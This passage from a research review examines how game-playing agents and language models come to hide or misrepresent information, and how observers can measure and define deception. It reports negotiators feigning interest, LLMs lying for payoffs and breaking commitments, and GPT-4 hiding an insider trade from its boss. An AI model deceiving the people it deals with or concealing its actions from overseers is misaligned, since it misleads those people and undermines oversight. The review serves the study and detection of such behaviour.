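Aitchison and colleagues found that the bonus improved red's score, but in Sane and colleagues' version of the same game it halved red's win rate. Sane and colleagues argue that an agent that tries to look innocent at every step becomes unnaturally cautious, and that observers notice. They do not test this explanation directly. The difference could also come from training, since Aitchison and colleagues saw the improvement only late in training, and Sane and colleagues report that both PPO and the bonus method collapsed during training in this game. In *Avalon*, one of the three runs with the bonus won 44% of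 games, more than any PPO run, while the other two won about 15%. Both papers have too few runs to settle whether rewarding deception helps an agent win.

D-BOS has no term for deception in its objective, so it supports the idea that reward can determine whether an agent hides or reveals information. But it is limited in the same way as the fruit buyer, because its designers supplied the rule observers use to update their beliefs and the agent only had to learn which beliefs were valuable.

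### Negotiators that feigned interest

In an older experiment, agents learned to negotiate in ordinary English. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person knew what the items were worth to them but not to the other. The whole set was worth 10 points to each person, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

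A neural network first learned to imitate these conversations. A copy then practised against a fixed version of the imitator and adjusted its messages to score more points. The best negotiator also planned ahead: before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

Against the original imitator, this negotiator averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2. It also learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it. In one conversation with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. It opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to give up the books and keep only the hats. The person accepted and scored 6 points to the program's 10. If the person had known that the books were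 worthless to the program, they could have held out for one of the hats, which would have given them 8 points and the program 5.

Lewis and colleagues write that the agents "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. They also note that people in the training conversations were generally honest, so the imitator would seldom have chosen a deceptive message on its own. But IBTimes UK's *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans* quotes the same researchers calling feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly". The program could have found examples in its training data and learned from the rewards to use the tactic more often. To tell whether it discovered the tactic or copied it, one would need to know how often the imitator feigned interest before any training on rewards. Lewis and colleagues report many cases but don't make this comparison.

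The program also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, a less successful habit whose origin is easier to trace. In the human conversations, people rarely went on negotiating after such words, so the simulated partner tended to give in. Real people found it frustrating. The program planned using a model of its partner that was wrong about how people react to being tricked and to stubbornness. The share of conversations with people that ended in a deal fell from 77% for the imitator to 57% for the best negotiator, because many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

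### Language models with payoffs but no instruction to deceive

Large language models have learned from far more human text than the negotiators had. Researchers now test them by describing a game and its payoffs and letting the model choose a strategy. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play two-player games with two options. The model secretly chose an option, then sent the other player a message before that player chose. A message counted as deceptive if it named a different option from the one the model had chosen.

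The researchers ran each game 144 times per model and changed one feature at a time. The table shows totals for all eight models.

| Version of the game | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| One player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ | 19% |
| Same game, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 9% |
| Same game, but the other player has already chosen | 4% |
| Both players do best by cooperating, but one option is safer | 15% |
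| All payoffs are zero | 6% |

The models deceived most when their payoffs conflicted with the other player's and the message could still affect the outcome. Changing the order of play left the payoffs as they were but removed any benefit from lying, and most of the deception disappeared.

The results of the cooperative game are less straightforward. In 164 of the 172 deceptive messages, the model announced the option with the highest payoff if both players chose it, then took the safe one. The models also differed greatly in how often they deceived. Llama 3 70B did so in 71 of 144 rounds of the competitive game, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B also deceived 32 times when all payoffs were zero, so incentives can't explain all of its deception.

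Newer models' behaviour also depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often three models broke their commitments in six games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in 1,000 opportunities in one game but broke 62% of its commitments in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10% to 99%. Models that broke a commitment had usually described the plan in their private notes beforehand. They had done so in more than 90% of cases in the games where broken commitments were most common.

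Raw rates like these combine how often a game makes lying profitable with how often a model takes the opportunity. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) separates them. Before testing any model, the researchers list every possible set of public promises in a game and calculate whether a player could gain by breaking its own promise. A game with no such opportunities cannot produce strategic lies.

Payoffs don't explain why models behave so differently in the same game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent in a group knows which room is deadly. This agent was deceptive in anywhere from 6% of runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). The two Claude models usually gave a misleading signal by proposing the deadly room to lure another agent. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew, either by staying silent or by going along with a plan that put someone in that room.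 Despite these differences, the outcomes of the games varied little.

Some deception also doesn't seem to help the agent. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competing for contracts deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. When the researchers explicitly permitted deception, GPT-5's bids contained more of it, but win rates stayed below 12%. If the models had learned to deceive in this game because it earned them more, the extra deception should have helped.

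### What the training text leaves open

The robots' signals could only have come from selection in the arena. A language model's training text, however, contains descriptions of lies, bluffs and negotiations, and probably explanations of the games that researchers use. Taylor and Bergen acknowledge that the models may be reproducing strategies from that text, although their version with messages is less likely to appear in it. The changes they made to the games don't fully solve the problem, because people also lie more when it benefits them and when the listener has yet to decide. A model that imitates people well would show the same pattern.

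Training could also explain why some kinds of deception are rare. In the simulations of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models managing a shared resource lied about their intentions but almost never used the most severe kind of lie, backstabbing. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from game theory in their training text to avoid provoking retaliation, or that the restraint may have emerged in the game itself. Developers also train models to be helpful and honest, which could lower rates of deception more in some models than in others.

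The prompt can also supply a motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. Nobody told it to lie, but the experiment gave it the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. On this view, the model continued a story in which a manager in that position lies, so the experiment shows that it can produce consistent deceptive behaviour but not that it has a deceptive aim of its own.

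In most of these experiments, the model is also only told about the points in its prompt. It doesn't learn from them, because scoring more points doesn't change the model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which puts language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, draws the same distinction between ready-made senders and senders trained inside the game. A cleaner test would train copies of one model in two versions of a game, one in which misleading the receiver earns more and one in which it earns less. If the copies started out equally deceptive and then diverged, the difference would have to come from the rewards rather than from the model's earlier training.

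## What can an observer conclude from signals that reveal little?

Emergent communication is signalling that agents develop through training or planning, without a designer who fixes what the signals mean. An observer therefore has to infer what the agents are communicating, and mutual information is a natural first measure. If it is low, the agents may have nothing to communicate or may be hiding something, and the observer can't tell which from mutual information alone.

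### Six causes of a low number

In the house and fruit examples, a buyer's behaviour could reveal little about its preferences for any of these reasons:

- Noise: buyers act partly at random.
- Incompetence: a keen buyer has not yet learned that it would enjoy a long visit.
- No reason to signal: a long visit is worth nothing to a keen buyer, and nobody sets a price or offers help in response.
- Pooling: buyers with different tastes all take the close apple, and the seller knows that they do.
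- A hiding term: the designer has put a price on each bit revealed.
- Planning around an observer: the buyer works out that a short visit will lower the price.

The causes overlap, since pooling is a pattern of behaviour that planning or a hiding term can produce.

Two of them can easily give the same figure. Suppose half of all house buyers are keen, as before. In one market the buyers are honest but erratic, so keen buyers linger 75% of the time and lukewarm buyers 25%. In the other, lukewarm buyers always leave early, and a penalty of about $3,780 per bit makes keen buyers linger a third of the time.

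| | Erratic buyers | Buyers with a hiding term |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the visit | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Chance that a buyer who lingers is keen | 75% | 100% |
| Chance that a buyer who leaves early is keen | 25% | 40% |
| Seller's best price after a short visit | $460,000 | $500,000 |

To choose the right price, a seller needs to know the buyers' policy, meaning how often each type lingers, and not just the number of bits.

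Even an observer who knows an agent's full policy may not be able to tell why its signals reveal little. A keen buyer with a penalty of $5,000 per bit always leaves early, and so does a ToM(1) buyer that plans around a naive seller. Their behaviour is identical and reveals nothing, although only the first buyer's objective contains a term for information.

### Signals that nobody uses

Researchers who study emergent communication usually check whether a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, and whether it changes what the receiver does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call the first positive signalling and the second positive listening.

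A common measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between a sender's message m and its next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

One way to measure communication is by how much a message reveals about the sender's next action. A score of zero means the message reveals nothing about that action, but the sender may still be communicating, because the message may describe something the sender saw earlier. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) gives a broader version of the measure, which replaces the next action with the sender's whole history of states and actions.

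Lowe and colleagues found that speaker consistency can be positive even when no communication takes place. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks one of a few actions and a table gives the payoffs. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and each agent could send the other a message before acting. In the smallest games, speaker consistency reached 0.202, well above the level for random messages, so one agent appeared to be announcing its next move.

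The researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages the agents sent could no longer affect anything, but their speaker consistency was still 0.198. It was 0.171 when the part of the network that produced messages received no training. It fell to 0.028 only when actions and messages came from separate networks.

A sender's message tends to vary with its action, even if nobody reads the message, because the same network produces both. To choose a good action, the network's inner layers have to sort situations by which action suits them, and the message comes from those same layers. An observer who noticed the pattern would learn something true about the sender, but would be wrong to infer that the sender was informing anyone.

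A measure of listening can also miss communication that is taking place. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, and the other always gives the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "left" is left in half of the rounds and right in the other half. An observer who pools all the rounds finds no relationship between message and reply, although the message and the payoffs together determine the reply. The observer would also find no relationship if the agents used a private code whose meaning depended on something only they could see.

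Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. For each game separately, they change the message, record how the receiver's choice of action changes, and calculate the mutual information between message and action. In their smallest games, the measure was within 2% of its lowest possible value 89% of the time, so the receivers were mostly ignoring the messages. Jaques and colleagues developed a similar measure at the same time and used it as a reward.

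Both measures miss the influence of a sender that always behaves the same way, such as a ToM(1) fruit buyer that always takes a very close apple. An observer can detect this influence only by forcing the choice that the buyer avoids and seeing how the seller responds.

Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including the change in reward when agents get a communication channel. A higher reward is good evidence that agents use the channel, but an unchanged reward doesn't show that they ignore it, since they may reach the same result without it by convention.

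### Communication under partial conflict

None of these measures shows who benefits from a message. This matters less when agents share a goal, as they did in most early experiments.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only what the items were worth to itself. An agent could make a proposal, which was binding if the other agent accepted it, or send a string of symbols, which had no fixed meaning and committed it to nothing. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, and prosocial agents maximised the sum of both rewards.

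| Channel | Selfish agents, share of best joint reward | Prosocial agents, share of best joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Proposals and symbols | 87% | 92% |

The selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one, while the prosocial agents used them to reach a nearly optimal division. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that language requires cooperation, and they cite Crawford and Sobel for the view that we should not expect communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. Crawford and Sobel's result is less strict, since a sender in their model with a bias of 1/20 can still convey up to 1.40 bits.

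The failure therefore has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have had no reason to be understood, or they may have failed to invent a code that would have helped both. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents' lack of memory also contributed, because an agent that lied in one game faced no consequences in later ones.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the degree of conflict between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point on the circle. The receiver's target lies b degrees away from the sender's. Each agent's loss is the angle in degrees between the chosen point and its own target, so b = 0 is full cooperation and b = 180 is full conflict. Agents trained by standard methods learned to communicate under partial conflict, but they transferred less information as b grew, and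 almost none by b = 120.

The payoffs suggest why a sender might reveal little. If the receiver guesses at random, each agent loses 90 points on average. If the message reveals the target exactly and the receiver uses it to reach its own target, the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses b points. The sender therefore does better than under random guessing only if b is below 90. At b = 120, it would lose 120 points by revealing the target, so it does better to send noise.

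The circle also shows why joint reward is a poor test of honest communication. When b = 60, the receiver might reach its own target (losing 0 while the sender loses 60), the sender might trick it into choosing the sender's target (the reverse), or they might settle halfway between the targets and lose 30 each. In all three cases, the message strongly influences the receiver and the total loss is 60, far less than the 180 they would lose without information. *Emergent Communication under Competition* therefore counts an exchange as communication instead of manipulation only if both agents do better than they would without it. In a rerun of Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, the agent in the stronger position learned to mask its proposals.

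Language models already share a language, so they do not have to invent one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of them decided how much to take from a limited supply. Under competitive conditions, free conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, and the share of rounds in which their requests stayed within the supply rose from 21.8% to 69.5%. The comparison is a little uneven because the games without conversation paired each model only with itself, but the gain is large. It suggests that much of the selfish agents' silence in Cao and colleagues' game came from the difficulty of inventing a language.

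A language model's messages may also be informative for reasons unrelated to the game. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a tension between the models' training as helpful assistants and the demands of competitive play, which makes the models especially sensitive to prompts and to other agents' behaviour. A model could reveal its plans because training made it forthcoming, even when hiding them would earn it a higher payoff.

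An agent can also stay silent for strategic reasons other than deception. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) studies a pursuer for which communicating has a drawback, and which learns to predict its opponent's movements. The pursuer's predictions became more uncertain in the steps before it communicated, but not before its other actions. Between messages, it stayed quiet largely because its predictions were still good enough.

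### When does hiding or misleading count as deception?

There is no standard answer. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive game algorithms did not formally define deception.

The decoy apple and the poker face show where the existing definitions differ. The buyer takes the apple from distance 1 even though it is worth only 0.5 to the buyer, and a naive seller concludes that it is worth at least 1. An informed seller learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit, as the buyer knows it will. The poker player keeps the same expression whatever the cards, and the opponent knows this.

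Kopp and colleagues define deception by its aim, which is to create or maintain a false belief. Their four types are degradation, corruption, denial (preventing the victim from collecting information) and subversion (changing how the victim processes it). The decoy apple fits corruption, because a naive seller can't distinguish it from a sincere choice. It is less clear whether the buyer "aims" at a false belief, since its only goal is a low price and the false belief is a means to that goal.

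The poker face is one of the types but does not meet the definition, because it leaves opponents uncertain but not mistaken. The same is true of one of Kopp and colleagues' examples of denial, in which a card player sits in front of a bright window so that opponents, who know that they can't see, cannot read any tells.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms starts from the content of a signal. As Martínez explains, this is a list with one entry for each possible state of the world:

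log₂ Pr(state | signal) − log₂ Pr(state)

An entry is positive if the signal makes the corresponding state more likely. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers that of the true one. He calls a misleading signal deceptive if the sender does better than it would if the receiver knew the truth.

Skyrms's main example has three equally likely states. The sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2, and another for state 3. After the shared signal, the receiver chooses a compromise that gives it a payoff of 8 and the sender 10. If the receiver knew the state, it would get 10 and the sender only 2. In state 1, the shared signal raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half, so Skyrms counts it as deceptive.

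That seems harsh, because the signal also raises the probability of the true state from a third to a half. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, which this one does not. But some arrangements that look fair include signals that are misleading even by this stricter test. Martínez constructs one that divides the benefits evenly between sender and receiver, yet one of its signals sometimes lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30%.

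Both tests calculate probabilities from the sender's actual strategy. Every ToM(1) buyer takes the decoy apple at this distance, so the choice leaves all the probabilities unchanged. By both tests, it therefore has no content and cannot be misleading, even though the naive seller draws a false conclusion from it. The tests would detect the seller's error only if they used the seller's own model of buyers to calculate the probabilities.

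With that change, Skyrms's test also classes honest buyers as deceptive. Suppose a buyer values the apple at 7 and takes it openly. The naive seller rules out values below 1 and raises the probability of every other value, including false ones such as 3. It charges 5.25, while a seller that knew the true value would charge almost 7. Fallis and Lewis's test, with a logarithmic score for accuracy, doesn't class this buyer as deceptive, because the seller now gives the true value a higher probability. It still classes the buyer with the decoy as deceptive.

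The functional definition that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares the actual game with one in which the receiver can see the hidden fact, without referring to beliefs or intentions. The sender has an incentive to deceive if two conditions hold in equilibrium: the sender influences the receiver only because the receiver can't see the fact, and the receiver would act differently if it could. The definition deliberately includes omissions, so it covers the decoy apple with the informed seller. It also covers the poker face if the opponent would play differently after seeing the cards. But it applies only in equilibrium, so it does not directly cover a buyer that exploits a naive seller.

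Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a different definition, from work by Ward and others, that does refer to belief and intention. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if:

1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the claim.

The definition uses behaviour to determine what an agent believes and intends. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that the claim was false. A sender intends a result if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had that result been guaranteed anyway.

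In the decoy case, the claim is that the apple is worth at least 1 to the buyer. The naive seller sets the same price it would set if it had observed this, and it would raise the orange price to 9 if it had observed the opposite. The buyer intends the low price, because it would have taken the orange if that price had been guaranteed. All the conditions hold for the naive seller. The informed seller does not believe the claim, because it charges a different price from the one it would set if it had observed the claim to be true.

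Whether a signal that reveals nothing counts as deception depends on the odds. In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, a defender is strong 90% of the time, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. A weak defender would prefer to retreat but cares more about avoiding an attack, so both types defend. The attacker gives a 90% chance that the defender is strong, and holds back. When the defender is weak, the attacker is acting as though it had observed a strong one, which counts as a false belief and therefore as deception. Yet the attacker's odds are right, the signal carries no information, and the attacker would have held back without it.

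A sender can also deceive when its signals carry most of the information they could. In another of their games, a sender sees which of three numbers was drawn and reports it to a receiver, which bets on it. One time in ten, the sender earns more from a particular wrong bet, so it reports the wrong number. Its reports still carry 1.12 of a possible 1.58 bits, and the receiver does best by betting on the reported number.

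Alon and colleagues, in their work on detecting deceivers, call a policy deceptive if it "knowingly installs false belief". Three conditions make this precise. The policy must earn the deceiver at least as much reward as any other policy would. For some period, the victim must consider a wrong type of opponent at least as likely as the true one. The victim must also earn less reward than it would have if it had recognised the deception.

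The condition about beliefs is weak on its own, because a victim that knows nothing and considers every type equally likely also satisfies it. The loss of reward therefore mostly determines which cases qualify. The naive fruit seller earns 4.75 from the orange lover, while one that recognised the trick would earn 5. The informed seller and the poker opponent have no trick left to recognise, so they lose nothing by this measure.

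A real victim can't calculate what a wiser version of itself would earn, so Alon and colleagues suggest comparing the victim's actual reward with the reward it expected. After seeing the apple, the naive seller expects 5.01 and gets 4.75. But it would also get 4.75 from an honest buyer that values the apple at 3, takes it for its own sake and then buys the orange, so the gap in a single sale is not evidence of deception.

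| Definition | Decoy apple, naive seller | Decoy apple, informed seller | Poker face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopp and colleagues, by aim | Yes, if planning counts as aiming | No | No, though their types include it |
| Skyrms, from the sender's actual strategy | No | No | No |
| Fallis and Lewis, from the receiver's model | Yes | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues, functional | Not covered | Yes | Yes |
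| Intention-based | Yes | No | Depends on the odds |
| Alon and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

The choice of definition should depend on its use. The functional definition suits someone who relies on an agent to report faults, because they need to know about omissions. Someone who wants to know whether a receiver holds a wrong model needs a definition based on the receiver's beliefs. *Deception in Dialogue* moves in that direction for language models by measuring "belief misalignment". Floreano's robots evolved misleading light signals without any model of each other, so they would meet a definition based on effects but not Alon and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to mislead knowingly.

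### Tests that change the situation

Causes that produce the same behaviour in one situation often produce different behaviour in another. Suppose keen house buyers always leave early when a naive seller is watching. The table shows what a keen buyer would do in three other situations. The adviser, from the earlier example, earns a fee for finding the buyer a house it loves.

| Why the keen buyer leaves early | Nobody watches | An adviser watches | A skeptical seller watches |
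|---|---|---|---|
| It gets nothing from a long visit | Leaves | Lingers if the help is worth it | Leaves |
| A penalty of $5,000 per bit, trained alone | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| A habit learned with a naive seller | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| The same habit, after relearning in each situation | Lingers | Lingers | Lingers |
| Planning that takes every seller for naive | Lingers | Lingers | Leaves |
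| Planning with a correct model of each observer | Lingers | Lingers | Lingers |

The simplest test is to remove the observer. If the buyer starts to linger, its short visits depended on someone watching. If its visits stay short, the buyer may have a hiding term, a fixed habit or no interest in tours, or it may not have noticed that the seller has left.

An agent's behaviour can also change because of a malfunction. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so setting all messages to zero may disrupt an agent even if the messages carried no useful information. A fair test would include an equally unfamiliar change unrelated to the observer.

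Sahbane and colleagues tried a version of this test during training by cutting the link between the sender's action and the receiver's decision. In the war game, the weak defender then learned to retreat, which is the honest policy. In the game with three numbers, the sender learned nothing, because influencing the receiver was its only way to score. An uninformative signal from a sender that cannot influence the receiver may mean only that the sender has no reason to signal. A second method, which worked in both games, checked each new policy for deception and kept the last safe one if the new one failed. It had to examine every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

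Another comparison keeps the observer but changes what it can see. If the seller can already see how keen the buyer is, a short visit no longer lowers the price, so a buyer that takes the seller's response into account should stay longer. Ward and colleagues' functional definition uses this comparison. If the seller's decision changes, the original signal left out something relevant to that decision, whatever the reason for the omission.

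An observer learns more when the seller sees only part of what the buyer does. Suppose the seller can see how long a visit lasts but can't hear the buyer's questions to a friend. A buyer that cuts the visit short but still asks eager questions is hiding selectively, which noise would not explain. Selective hiding doesn't prove planning, because trial and error could also produce it, as could a hiding term that covers only what the seller sees, like Strouse and colleagues' version for visible states.

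Aligning the agent's payoffs with the observer's tests whether the agent reveals little because their interests conflict. The baseline is how much the agent would reveal if it had no model of its observer. If it reveals less than this to an opponent and more to a friend, as the fruit buyer did, it is responding to the payoffs, since a fixed penalty on information would not produce this pattern. If it reveals equally little to both, the cause could be a penalty, noise or failure to recognise the friend.

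Comparing a naive receiver with a skeptical one helps show where the sender's gain comes from. If the gain remains when the receiver has a correct model, as most of the orange lover's did, it comes mainly from hiding information. If it disappears, as the keen house buyer's did, it depended on the receiver's mistake.

The sender's reaction is harder to interpret. A buyer that stops leaving early when it meets a skeptical seller has detected the difference, but one that continues may be unable to model such a seller. The speed of the change is another clue. Alon and colleagues distinguish deceivers that have access to a victim's decision-making process from "black-box" deceivers, which learn only which inputs lead to which responses. A black-box deceiver has to relearn when the victim changes, while one that plans with an updated model of the victim can switch at once. After the black-box deceiver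 has relearned, the two may behave identically, as the table shows.

The hiding term and the habit produced the same behaviour in every column, but inspecting the objective can tell them apart. If the objective contains a hiding term, the designer can remove it, retrain the agent and see whether it still hides information. The term may not look as if it is meant for secrecy, since Teh and colleagues used a penalty of similar form to help skills transfer between tasks.

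If an objective has no term for hiding information, an observer can rule out only that the agents were rewarded directly for doing so. Green soldiers in Rescue the General became harder to read without any bonus for misleading, possibly because of how blue soldiers treated them. An observer would therefore also need to know the payoffs, what each agent can see and which opponents it trained with. The main influence on a language model's messages is the text and feedback it learned from, which the prompt may omit even if it includes every payoff in the game.
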